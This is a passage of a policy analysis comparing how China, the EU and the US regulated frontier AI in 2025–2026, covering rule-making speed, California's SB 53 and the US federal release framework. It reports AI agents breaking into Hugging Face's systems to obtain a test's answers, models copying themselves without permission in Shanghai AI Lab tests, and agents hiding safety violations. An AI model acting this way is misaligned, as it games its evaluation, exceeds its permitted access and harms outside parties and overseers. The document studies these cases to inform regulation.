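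### How far AI moves while a rule is written

The companion rule took roughly seven months from draft to force, which is fast for any government. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, offers a way to judge whether it is fast enough for AI. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026, METR reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over *t* months, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of:

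2^(*t*/3.6)

| Step in China's rule-making | Months | Doublings at the 2026 pace | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rule, draft to force (2023) | 4 | 1.1 | About 2-fold |
| Companion rule, draft to force (2025–2026) | 7 | 1.9 | Almost 4-fold |
| Framework 1.0 to 2.0 (2024–2025) | 12 | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| First chatbot test document to national standard in force (2024–2025) | 21 | 5.8 | 57-fold |

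At this pace, if a model could handle a two-hour task when the CAC published its draft rule on AI companions, its successor would be able to handle a task of nearly eight hours when the rule took effect. In the year between one framework and the next, the length of task a model could handle would grow from two hours to 20.

The older rows use the 2026 pace, though progress may have been slower in those years. METR put the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours in November 2026. That is one doubling every 4.2 months, although METR moved to harder tasks between the two estimates. Even at that rate, the horizon would double almost three times between one yearly framework and the next.

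The comparison doesn't directly measure harm. METR's tasks are largely software problems, and a model that can handle programming tasks four times as long is not therefore four times as good at making a lonely teenager dependent on it. A reminder to take a break after two hours is as sensible with a new model as with an old one. The seven months also exclude the time officials must have spent noticing the problem and writing the draft. A faster procedure might have produced a worse rule, because the CAC used the months after the draft to remove a duty that few companies could have met.

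Speed matters most when a rule depends on what models can do. If officials set a test for whether an agent can break into a computer network, and agents improve tenfold before the next revision, most of the questions may be too easy to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. Regulators could reduce this problem by naming the danger in the rule and letting a technical body replace the questions every few months. TC260 already has chatbot providers update their test questions monthly, though those questions cover content rather than capabilities.

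### One law or many

In 2023 China's cabinet, the State Council, announced that it would work towards an Artificial Intelligence Law. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) places the announcement a few months after ChatGPT became famous. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), led by Zhou Hui, published a draft that August and have revised it twice. Zhang Linghan, who later warned about open models without safeguards, led a group at the China University of Political Science and Law that wrote another. A group at Nanjing University added a third in April 2026.

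None of these is a government text, and they differ in how much detail they would put into law. The first two are about 30 pages each. The Nanjing draft is 13 pages and is presented as a "basic law", which would state principles and leave the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had proposed separate laws alongside it for managing risk, promoting innovation and governing the state's own use of AI.

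Meanwhile, the legislature's plans stopped listing an AI law by name, though those for both 2025 and 2026 mention AI legislation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded in late 2025 that the legislature was still considering a comprehensive law but did not treat it as urgent. Chambers describes a move away from a standalone law and towards promoting the "healthy development" of AI within existing laws.

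In spring 2026, officials and commentators seemed to disagree in public. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026) reported that Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature, promised in March to step up research on AI legislation. The justice minister said much the same three days later. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that passing a systematic one was "not advisable". According to Concordia AI, the reason was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

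In May, the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation in the preface to its plan for the year, translated in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). But the plan named 14 draft laws to send to the legislature, on subjects from banking to earthquakes, and none was about AI. In June, Zhang (2026) reported in *Surge in AI-related court cases* that a growing number of disputes over AI had led to more calls for a clear legal framework.

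Officials repeated the promise in November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted then that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The promises are weaker evidence that a law is coming than a named bill would be, because a government can keep accelerating research into a law for years without publishing a draft.

Zhou gives the fullest case for a comprehensive law. He argues that the current mix of high-level principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations is poorly coordinated and poorly implemented, with no clear division of authority. He also rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

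Two other scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS and Dai Xin of Peking University, defended the existing sequence in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They would start with rules for particular sectors, gather experience from courts and local trials, and pass a national law once the necessary conditions exist. They argue that AI's risks differ greatly between industries and that a comprehensive law tends to be too general. They would also move the rules on algorithm registration and security assessment into higher-ranking law when appropriate, which would make them easier to enforce.

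China's plan for 2026 to 2030 takes a similar approach, calling for "trigger-based regulation". A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan explains that regulators let innovation proceed and intervene quickly when a concrete risk emerges. This can work well, as it did with the companion rule, where surveys and news reports revealed children's dependence on chatbots while there was still time to act. But the first concrete sign of a pandemic virus might be the outbreak itself, when it would be too late to prevent one. Zhou's safety valve would let the government suspend a project in response to a warning, but someone would have to test models to obtain that warning, and officials would have to know that the project exists.

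A general law need not be rigid, because lawmakers choose which details to fix in it. The 2025 version of the CASS draft would require the government to review existing regulations and to change or abolish those that hinder innovation or compromise safety. A legislature could also write into the law a duty to test for dangerous capabilities and leave the list of capabilities to a technical body.

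A comprehensive law might still miss model-level risks, which is a broader problem for its supporters. The CASS draft contains a licensing system, but only for high-risk applications. The Nanjing draft prohibits uses such as terrorism and lists high-risk activities mostly by sector, including health care, finance and education. It also covers systems whose capabilities might cause systemic risk, but the capabilities it names, such as mass dissemination and social mobilisation, have more to do with public opinion than with weapons. Neither draft provides a procedure for dealing with a model that helps people make a virus.

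One provision of the CASS draft would help more directly by protecting employees who report serious hazards or falsified security assessments, which no rule for a single product does. It would also require companies to set up internal channels for such reports and give whistleblowers a route to the central government.

### Complaints about China's record

Angela Huyue Zhang, the legal scholar who described how little some companies need to do to register, argues that China enforces its AI rules leniently because the government wants the industry to grow. The size of the fines supports her argument. The maximum fine under the companion rule is about €26,000, whereas Italy's data protection authority fined the operator of Replika, an American companion app, €5 million in April 2025. The rules themselves are also lenient in places. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Chinese legal scholars and industry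 experts, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that China's rules favour innovation by exempting research and the open release of models.

The power to suspend a product, however, matters more than the fine, as it did with Toutiao in 2018. When Alibaba closed a popular service overnight on 15 July 2026, it was not for fear of a €26,000 fine. But the power to suspend helps only where there is a rule to enforce. The CAC had given companies almost no specific rules on dangerous capabilities, and strict enforcement would not have changed that.

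A second group of critics finds that Chinese developers disclose too little about safety. In April 2025, Alibaba published an unusually open account of its methods, which described a platform for simulating attacks on its models and a system that screens both questions and answers. Concordia AI welcomed the openness but found that most of the work was meant to comply with Chinese regulations and that the report did not discuss catastrophic risks. The *Science* article, despite its industry co-authors, urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems.

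Companies may test their models more thoroughly than their public disclosures show. They send their assessments to the CAC privately, and a developer might examine a model for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. But outsiders cannot check unpublished tests, and other developers cannot learn from them. Chinese researchers do publish worrying results about models in general. In 2025, a team at Shanghai AI Lab tested whether 21 models would copy themselves without permission in situations such as a cut to their computing resources, and more than half showed a tendency to do so.

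Others complain that political censorship draws attention away from frontier risk. Sheehan and Singer, who welcome much in the second framework, agree that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect this to continue. This also affects testing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, reported in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

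The censors' tools could serve other purposes, however. A regulator that can make every public chatbot answer 1,000 test questions about content could add 100 about pathogens without a new law. The party also has its own reason to worry about loss of control, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the party's control. But by the spring of 2026, regulators had the testing system and still had not added questions about pathogens, which suggests that the obstacle was low priority more than a lack of capacity.

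CAICT's own report was evidence for that suspicion. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority because they were likely but did limited damage. Loss of control over human-level AI was "medium-low" because, although it would be extremely severe, it seemed unlikely in the near term and depended on technology that did not yet exist. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, since CAICT's president had spoken publicly about the importance of these risks.

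Ranking risks this way can put a smaller expected harm above a larger one. Suppose a data leak has a 90 per cent chance of happening this year and would do 1 unit of harm, while loss of control has a 0.1 per cent chance and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 10 from loss of control, but a ranking that marks down unlikely dangers can put the leak first unless it gives severity enough weight. Treating immature technology as a reason for delay adds to the problem, because the best time to prepare is before the technology matures.

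CAICT's defenders can answer that a risk can be important without being a priority for regulation. Officials cannot write a useful test for a behaviour that nobody knows how to measure, and CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It also tested for a nearer frontier risk. Using 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and CAICT rated two of the models high-risk. CAICT's ranking of risks was a judgement about likelihood as of November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which gave CAICT good reason to revise the ranking.

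## Europe and the United States revise their rules for models, 2025 and 2026

By the spring of 2026, no Chinese rule required chatbot providers to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or might escape human control. Most of the leading American developers had by then promised to test for both under a European code of practice, which spells out the AI Act's brief duties for the most capable models.

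### What a developer owes the AI Office

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate other models as carrying systemic risk and change the threshold without a new law. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

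Lawmakers left the details to a code that the Commission's AI Office would organise with governments, researchers, campaigners and companies. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, the political scientist Crum (2025) reads this as an admission that officials could hardly keep up with the technology unless the companies took part. Thirteen independent experts led the work, producing three drafts with comments from more than 1,000 participants and publishing the final text on 10 July 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that model developers got separate workshops with the drafters.

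Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in another way.

A signatory with a model above the threshold first writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk by what a model can do and states which safeguards each level requires. The company must then examine at least four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, usually with outside evaluators as well, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it has to add safeguards or withhold the model.

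The AI Office receives a report on all this by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases. No official has to approve the model, so the procedure is not a licence. After release, the company has two days to file an initial report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach, including one in which the model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, and ten days for a death. Incident reports should mention any related pattern of near misses, so a near miss that never leads to a serious incident may go unreported.

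A European signatory must ask about weapons but largely sets its own pass mark, whereas the Chengdu start-up in the earlier example had to reach fixed pass marks on questions that left weapons out. Letting signatories do this is defensible while nobody agrees on what a good score would be, provided that someone at the AI Office can recognise a poor score.

The drafters expected a review of the code at least every two years. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to reassess their frameworks every year and to update the reports on their most capable models about every six months. Task length would still roughly triple between those updates. This arrangement lets the tests change while the rules stay the same, which is sensible if the companies keep making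 the tests harder.

The AI Office gained its main enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, far more than any fine set in China's AI rules. Crum expects fines only at the end of a long exchange in which the company can respond and fix the problem. Such a slow process suits a disputed test result better than a model that is already helping people attack hospitals.

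### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act's remaining duties were to begin. It gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses.

| Duties | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
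| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The official reason for the long delays was that the supporting institutions were not ready. Standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to comply, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise those companies. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. They presented the change as learning from the parts of the Act already in force. Because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect, this experience showed how difficult it was to prepare to regulate, but not whether the duties protected people.

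The law firm Steptoe points out that the duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. Although the Act began as a list of uses, its rules for models therefore took effect more than two years before its rules for most high-risk uses.

The use of xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make fake nude images of real people shocked officials and the public. Legislators also added a ban after the scandal, and Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

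The ban covers sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. It applies to apps designed to make such material, and to general systems if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider may still develop a model that is technically able to make it. Europe thus added a narrow rule about one harm to its horizontal law, and the rule can apply to an image generator with many legitimate uses.

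The Omnibus took effect about eight months after the Commission proposed it. China's companion rule took only a month less to go from draft to force. Horizontal laws can evidently change quickly when a deadline is close and most parties want the same thing. A new duty that the industry opposed might not take effect as quickly.

Two less noticed changes may matter more for frontier models. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most products built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another firm in the same group. It can now examine both GPT-5 and ChatGPT, request information and inspect premises. If an unrelated firm builds a hiring tool on GPT-5, a national authority still supervises the tool, so the AI Office would need reports from many countries to trace a fault in the model. Legislators also called for more permanent staff with technical expertise, but left funding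 to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

The other change, in July 2026, ended the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not even create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Revising the code will be easier without that formal step. But the Omnibus also removed the most direct way to make the code binding once it has been tested, as officials sometimes did with guidance in European water policy.

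### California tries again

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should regulate frontier models. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the senator who wrote SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall only on those whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. By combining a compute threshold for models with a revenue threshold for companies, it goes part of the way towards the law on large developers that Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed that July.

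A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a biological weapon or a model that evades control. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year and explain any important change. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or at release, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, which a rule about finished products would not require.

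Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve death or injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Reports of such deception would be similar to the reports of small disruptions that American nuclear operators learned from. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year. INPO sent every nuclear operator its analysis of each dangerous event, which is faster and more useful to an engineer than an annual summary.

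The law protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million. Because a company can be penalized for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise little. Unlike the AI Office, California has no power to evaluate a model itself, so journalists, researchers and rivals have to notice when a framework is too weak.

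The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department should look at the computing threshold first because, according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Anthropic would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model when it releases those models, even though it is a large developer. Europe's lower threshold is more likely to cover them.

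New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was originally stricter than California's law. The legislature's version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. Both laws require developers to publish safety plans. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office within its financial regulator. The act takes effect in 2027.

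Meanwhile, the Trump administration preferred lighter regulation and was trying to discourage state AI laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 in which President Trump told his advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy that would override state laws on AI.

### Washington takes control of releases

That preference weakened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave several agencies 60 days to set up a procedure for such models.

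The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and defends military networks, would lead decisions on which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. An early version allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The public usually gets a model only after the partners do, so public release could be delayed by more than 30 days.

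This rule covered models based on what they can do, so it did not rely on a training-computation threshold that becomes outdated. It was also narrow, as the tests covered cyberattacks and the order did not mention biological weapons or a model escaping human control. Trump stated in the order that the section did not authorise a mandatory licence.

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and a related model called Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

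The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it probably relied on export controls, which let officials impose an immediate licence requirement on a company by letter. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to a model. He considers the authority plausible but uncertain. Export rules had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them. The order could also have kept some of Anthropic's researchers from fixing the problem.

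The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those other models. At the time, the government was also fighting Anthropic in court over a separate attempt to blacklist the company as a supplier.

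Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that about 20 partners would have access at first, with the government approving each customer. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from many people, including those who defend computer networks.

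The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Customers regained access on 1 July, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* records, and a week later the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the approach volatile and warned that it undercut global safety efforts.

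### Is this licensing?

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework on 1 August but did not publish it. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the framework a de facto licensing system. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) added that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

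He had set out his reasoning in August in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the government now set the standard, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have a model, even though no single step amounted to a licence. OpenAI had volunteered two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. People with different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a preapproval regime that was voluntary only in name.

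The legal objection is that the government cannot require permission without a statute. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the order invoked none and predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory scheme based on it. The prediction is probably right about the order, but the government had used a different power against Anthropic. A company losing customers every day may also prefer settling in two weeks to winning in court after a year.

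Conner's description fits June and July well, when a public authority stopped two models, limited a third and then cleared all three. Whether it fits the months after August is less certain, because the published record does not show whether officials have delayed or refused any model under the finished framework. The system also lacks most of what the American licensing proposals of 2023 contained, such as published criteria, conditions that continue after release and required tests for several dangers. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the system applies only to certain models whose developers keep their code private. Someone who wanted an unsupervised model for hacking would therefore look first at the models it does not cover.

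China and the United States each had a part of a licensing system that the other lacked. Chinese officials publish their pass marks but do not test for dangerous capabilities. American officials do test for one such capability, but they keep the pass mark secret.

### What officials can learn in secret

Even with a secret procedure, the NSA can compare models if it tests them from several developers, and it can replace tests that have become too easy. It has good reason to hide the questions, since developers might train their models to pass and attackers might use the questions as a guide. The June order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers.

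Other people can learn much less. A developer that knows only its own case cannot tell whether another company has already solved the same problem. Independent researchers cannot check whether the tests predict real attacks, and legislators cannot judge whether 30 days is too short or too long. Officials could withhold the questions and still disclose which dangers they test for, how many models they have examined, how often they asked for changes and how long each review took. Protect Democracy, the group that published Allen's account, sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and its legal basis. Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished six weeks later.

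INPO was secretive too, but its members heard one another's grades. Developers under the American framework are not known to compare results this way.

A penalty default, a harsh fallback that pushes parties to work out something better, improves safety only if companies know what they must do to avoid it. The order against Anthropic may resemble one, and OpenAI cooperated soon afterwards. But Anthropic and the government could not agree on whether the flaw was serious, and officials reportedly planned to leave comparable models alone. Under those conditions, a company may conclude that staying on good terms with the White House protects it better than fixing its safeguards. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

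### When developers and governments test together

Frontier developers have reviewed each other's models, though rarely. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or planning attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

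Peers are good at producing findings like these, because each company had designed tests that the other had not. But only two of a handful of companies took part, and they examined models already on sale. Unlike INPO's teams, they did not inspect each other's security or watch each other's staff at work, and neither had to explain a bad result or repeat the exercise.

National AI safety institutes have worked together more regularly. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises included more countries and covered other languages, then AI agents. These exercises let the institutes check one another's methods, which is valuable because licences and safety reports depend on reliable tests. But the institutes cannot make a developer change anything.

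An institute can also review a developer directly. In 2025, the American institute examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found a way to take over the agent's computer session that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. This expert inspection worked, but it does not create the pressure that comes from rivals who face the same problem and can recognize a weak excuse.

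The EU has a more promising setting for such pressure. The AI Office chairs a taskforce where companies that have signed the code discuss how to apply it. These companies use similar procedures and report to the same office, which could ask each to defend its tests in front of the others. So far the taskforce only holds discussions and does not inspect or grade its members.

| Arrangement | Provisional common goal | Freedom over method | Reporting with peer review | Periodic revision |
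|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, with outside groups involved | Yes | Reports to the AI Office only | Planned |
| California's SB 53 | Partly; legislators set it | Yes | Public reports, no peer review | Yearly advice to legislators |
| US federal framework | Not public | Not public | None known | Not public |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests | Partly | Yes | Yes, once | None required |
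| Joint tests by institutes | Yes | Partly | Yes, among the testers | Yes, from one exercise to the next |
| EU signatory taskforce | Yes, through the code | Yes | Discussion without grades | Could inform the code |

Peer review remains rare partly because developers are rivals, and the events of June may have added another reason. If Sacks's account is right, a partner tested Anthropic's model and found a flaw, and the government took the model off the market. Catching a dangerous flaw this way is a success, but a developer that watched it happen might hesitate to let a competitor test its own model. INPO's members, by contrast, knew beforehand who would see its findings.

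### Is the AI Act experimentalist?

Crum argues that it is. The Act bans a few practices but otherwise consists mostly of procedures. Companies may choose their own methods if they document and justify them, and people outside the legislature write the standards later. He also sees two competing strategies. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, while the AI Office supervises models, and one strategy may eventually prove better and replace the other.

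Crum is right about the first two experimentalist steps. The code set common goals, which companies and outsiders had helped write, and let each developer choose how to meet them. The Act also allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Crum's claim that the Act did not address threats to human existence is too strong. Its preamble mentions models that escape control or copy themselves, and the code later made loss of control one of the four dangers that signatories must assess.

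He mainly asked whether other governments would copy Europe's law or learn from one another, and events since he wrote mostly support the second view. California chose published frameworks and incident reports, as the code's drafters had, but set its own threshold and added protection for employees. New York then rewrote its law to resemble California's.

The idea that the two strategies compete is less convincing. An authority that checks hiring tools and an office that checks whether a model can help make a virus look for different harms, so success at one does not show that the other is unnecessary. A competition also yields few lessons unless someone compares the results, and neither Crum nor the Act assigns that job to anyone.

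Sabel and Zeitlin's conditions for experimentalism also fit the Act's rules for high-risk uses better than its rules for general-purpose models. Their theory requires high uncertainty, which is present in both areas. But it also requires that no single authority can impose a solution, and the Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models. For high-risk uses, 27 countries will supervise similar products under the same law, much as they monitored rivers under the water directive. They could compare how many faulty hiring tools each found and ask why one country found so few.

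The Act also lets companies test new systems under official supervision in regulatory sandboxes. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, values such small trials because regulators get quick feedback and a failure does little harm. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to run its own sandbox and provides for closer cooperation among national sandboxes. A trial of a hiring tool can be kept small because the employer can recheck every rejection by hand, but if a model might copy itself out of the laboratory, the effects of a failure may spread beyond the trial.

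The experimentalist reading therefore fits Europe's rules for uses of AI better than its rules for models. But the duties for uses such as hiring will not start until December 2027, 28 months after the model duties took effect, and national authorities will have few results to compare until then.

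## The agent incident of July 2026 and what regulators did next

On 21 July 2026, six days before the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, OpenAI announced that agents it was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on the other models and software it offers to customers.

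Nobody had ordered the attack. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated independently in August, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Until then, most evidence about loss of control had come from simulations and expert judgement, so regulators who revise their rules from experience had little to draw on.

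### What the UN panel concluded

On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts appointed by the UN General Assembly to report on AI, published a brief about the break-in and summarised it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This can occur when a system has a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets it do so. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that all three conditions had now come together outside a laboratory experiment.

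The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, a failure that an inspector could notice and a company could fix. The panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better isolation might then work only until agents could understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

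The break-in is stronger evidence of poor isolation than of a general fault in training, because one incident cannot show how often training produces such behaviour. The Paper's *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？* (2026), an article from a Shanghai news site, reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed similar incidents in which their AI systems reached outside systems during tests. But some of these incidents happened partly because testers left an internet connection open by mistake.

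The panel also concluded that the problem for governments is shifting from models to agents. A regulator can learn a lot about a chatbot by reading its answers, but an agent's behaviour also depends on the tools, passwords and network connections people give it. The panel therefore wants safety checks to cover both the AI and the system around it. Narayanan and Kapoor had similarly argued in 2024 that safety depends on context as well as on the model. In July, however, the relevant context was inside the developer, which hospital and bank regulators had no reason to inspect.

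A local failure could also spread across organisations and borders, and the panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It recommended learning from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards, but doubted that these practices would be enough for more capable agents.

### Which rules could have helped

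The break-in provides a rough test of four ways to regulate AI.

| Type of rule | Would it have applied before release? | Who would have known of the danger? | What could it have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for one product or use | No, if it covered only products on sale | Hugging Face, once the attack had begun | Nothing beforehand |
| Licence to release a model | No, unless it also covered training and testing | Officials, when the company applied | The release, but not the test |
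| Duty on the developer | Yes | OpenAI's staff, and officials with a right to reports or inspections | The isolation and monitoring of the test |
| Shared incident reports | Yes, if they covered tests inside laboratories | The office receiving the reports, and other developers | OpenAI's precautions, if warnings had arrived in time |

A rule about coding assistants or security software would not have applied, because the agents were taking a test and had no customers. But a narrow rule could have covered the test itself. Governments regulate laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, whatever product the research may lead to. In the same way, they could require anyone who tests an AI system's hacking ability to isolate the test and watch it closely. Such a rule would be as specific as China's rule on AI companions and would act on the panel's immediate lesson. However, regulators had mostly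 written narrow rules for products, and to write this one in time they would have had to foresee an accident in a test.

A licence that applied only at release would have come too late, and might even have increased the danger by making developers run more tests of hacking ability. The broader scheme that Anderljung and colleagues described, which began before training, would have given officials a chance to ask about isolation, though they might not have asked.

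California's SB 53 covered some of the work large developers do before release, but no California official could inspect the test or order OpenAI to stop it. In Europe, the AI Office gained its main enforcement powers only in August, a few weeks after the attack. A duty on developers therefore fit this incident best, but the authorities lacked the powers to enforce it fully.

Incident reports might have given OpenAI a warning. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed three real websites during a test in May. California gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. If Google noticed the access at the time, a report within that period could have reached other developers by mid-June. But California's list of critical safety incidents probably did not cover the event, since most of the incidents on it involve death or injury. The state is also not required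 to send each report to other companies.

However, a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and California alleges that OpenAI ignored its own warning signs. AI developers had no equivalent of INPO, which sent inspectors to check whether each nuclear operator had learned from the others' accidents.

### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices.

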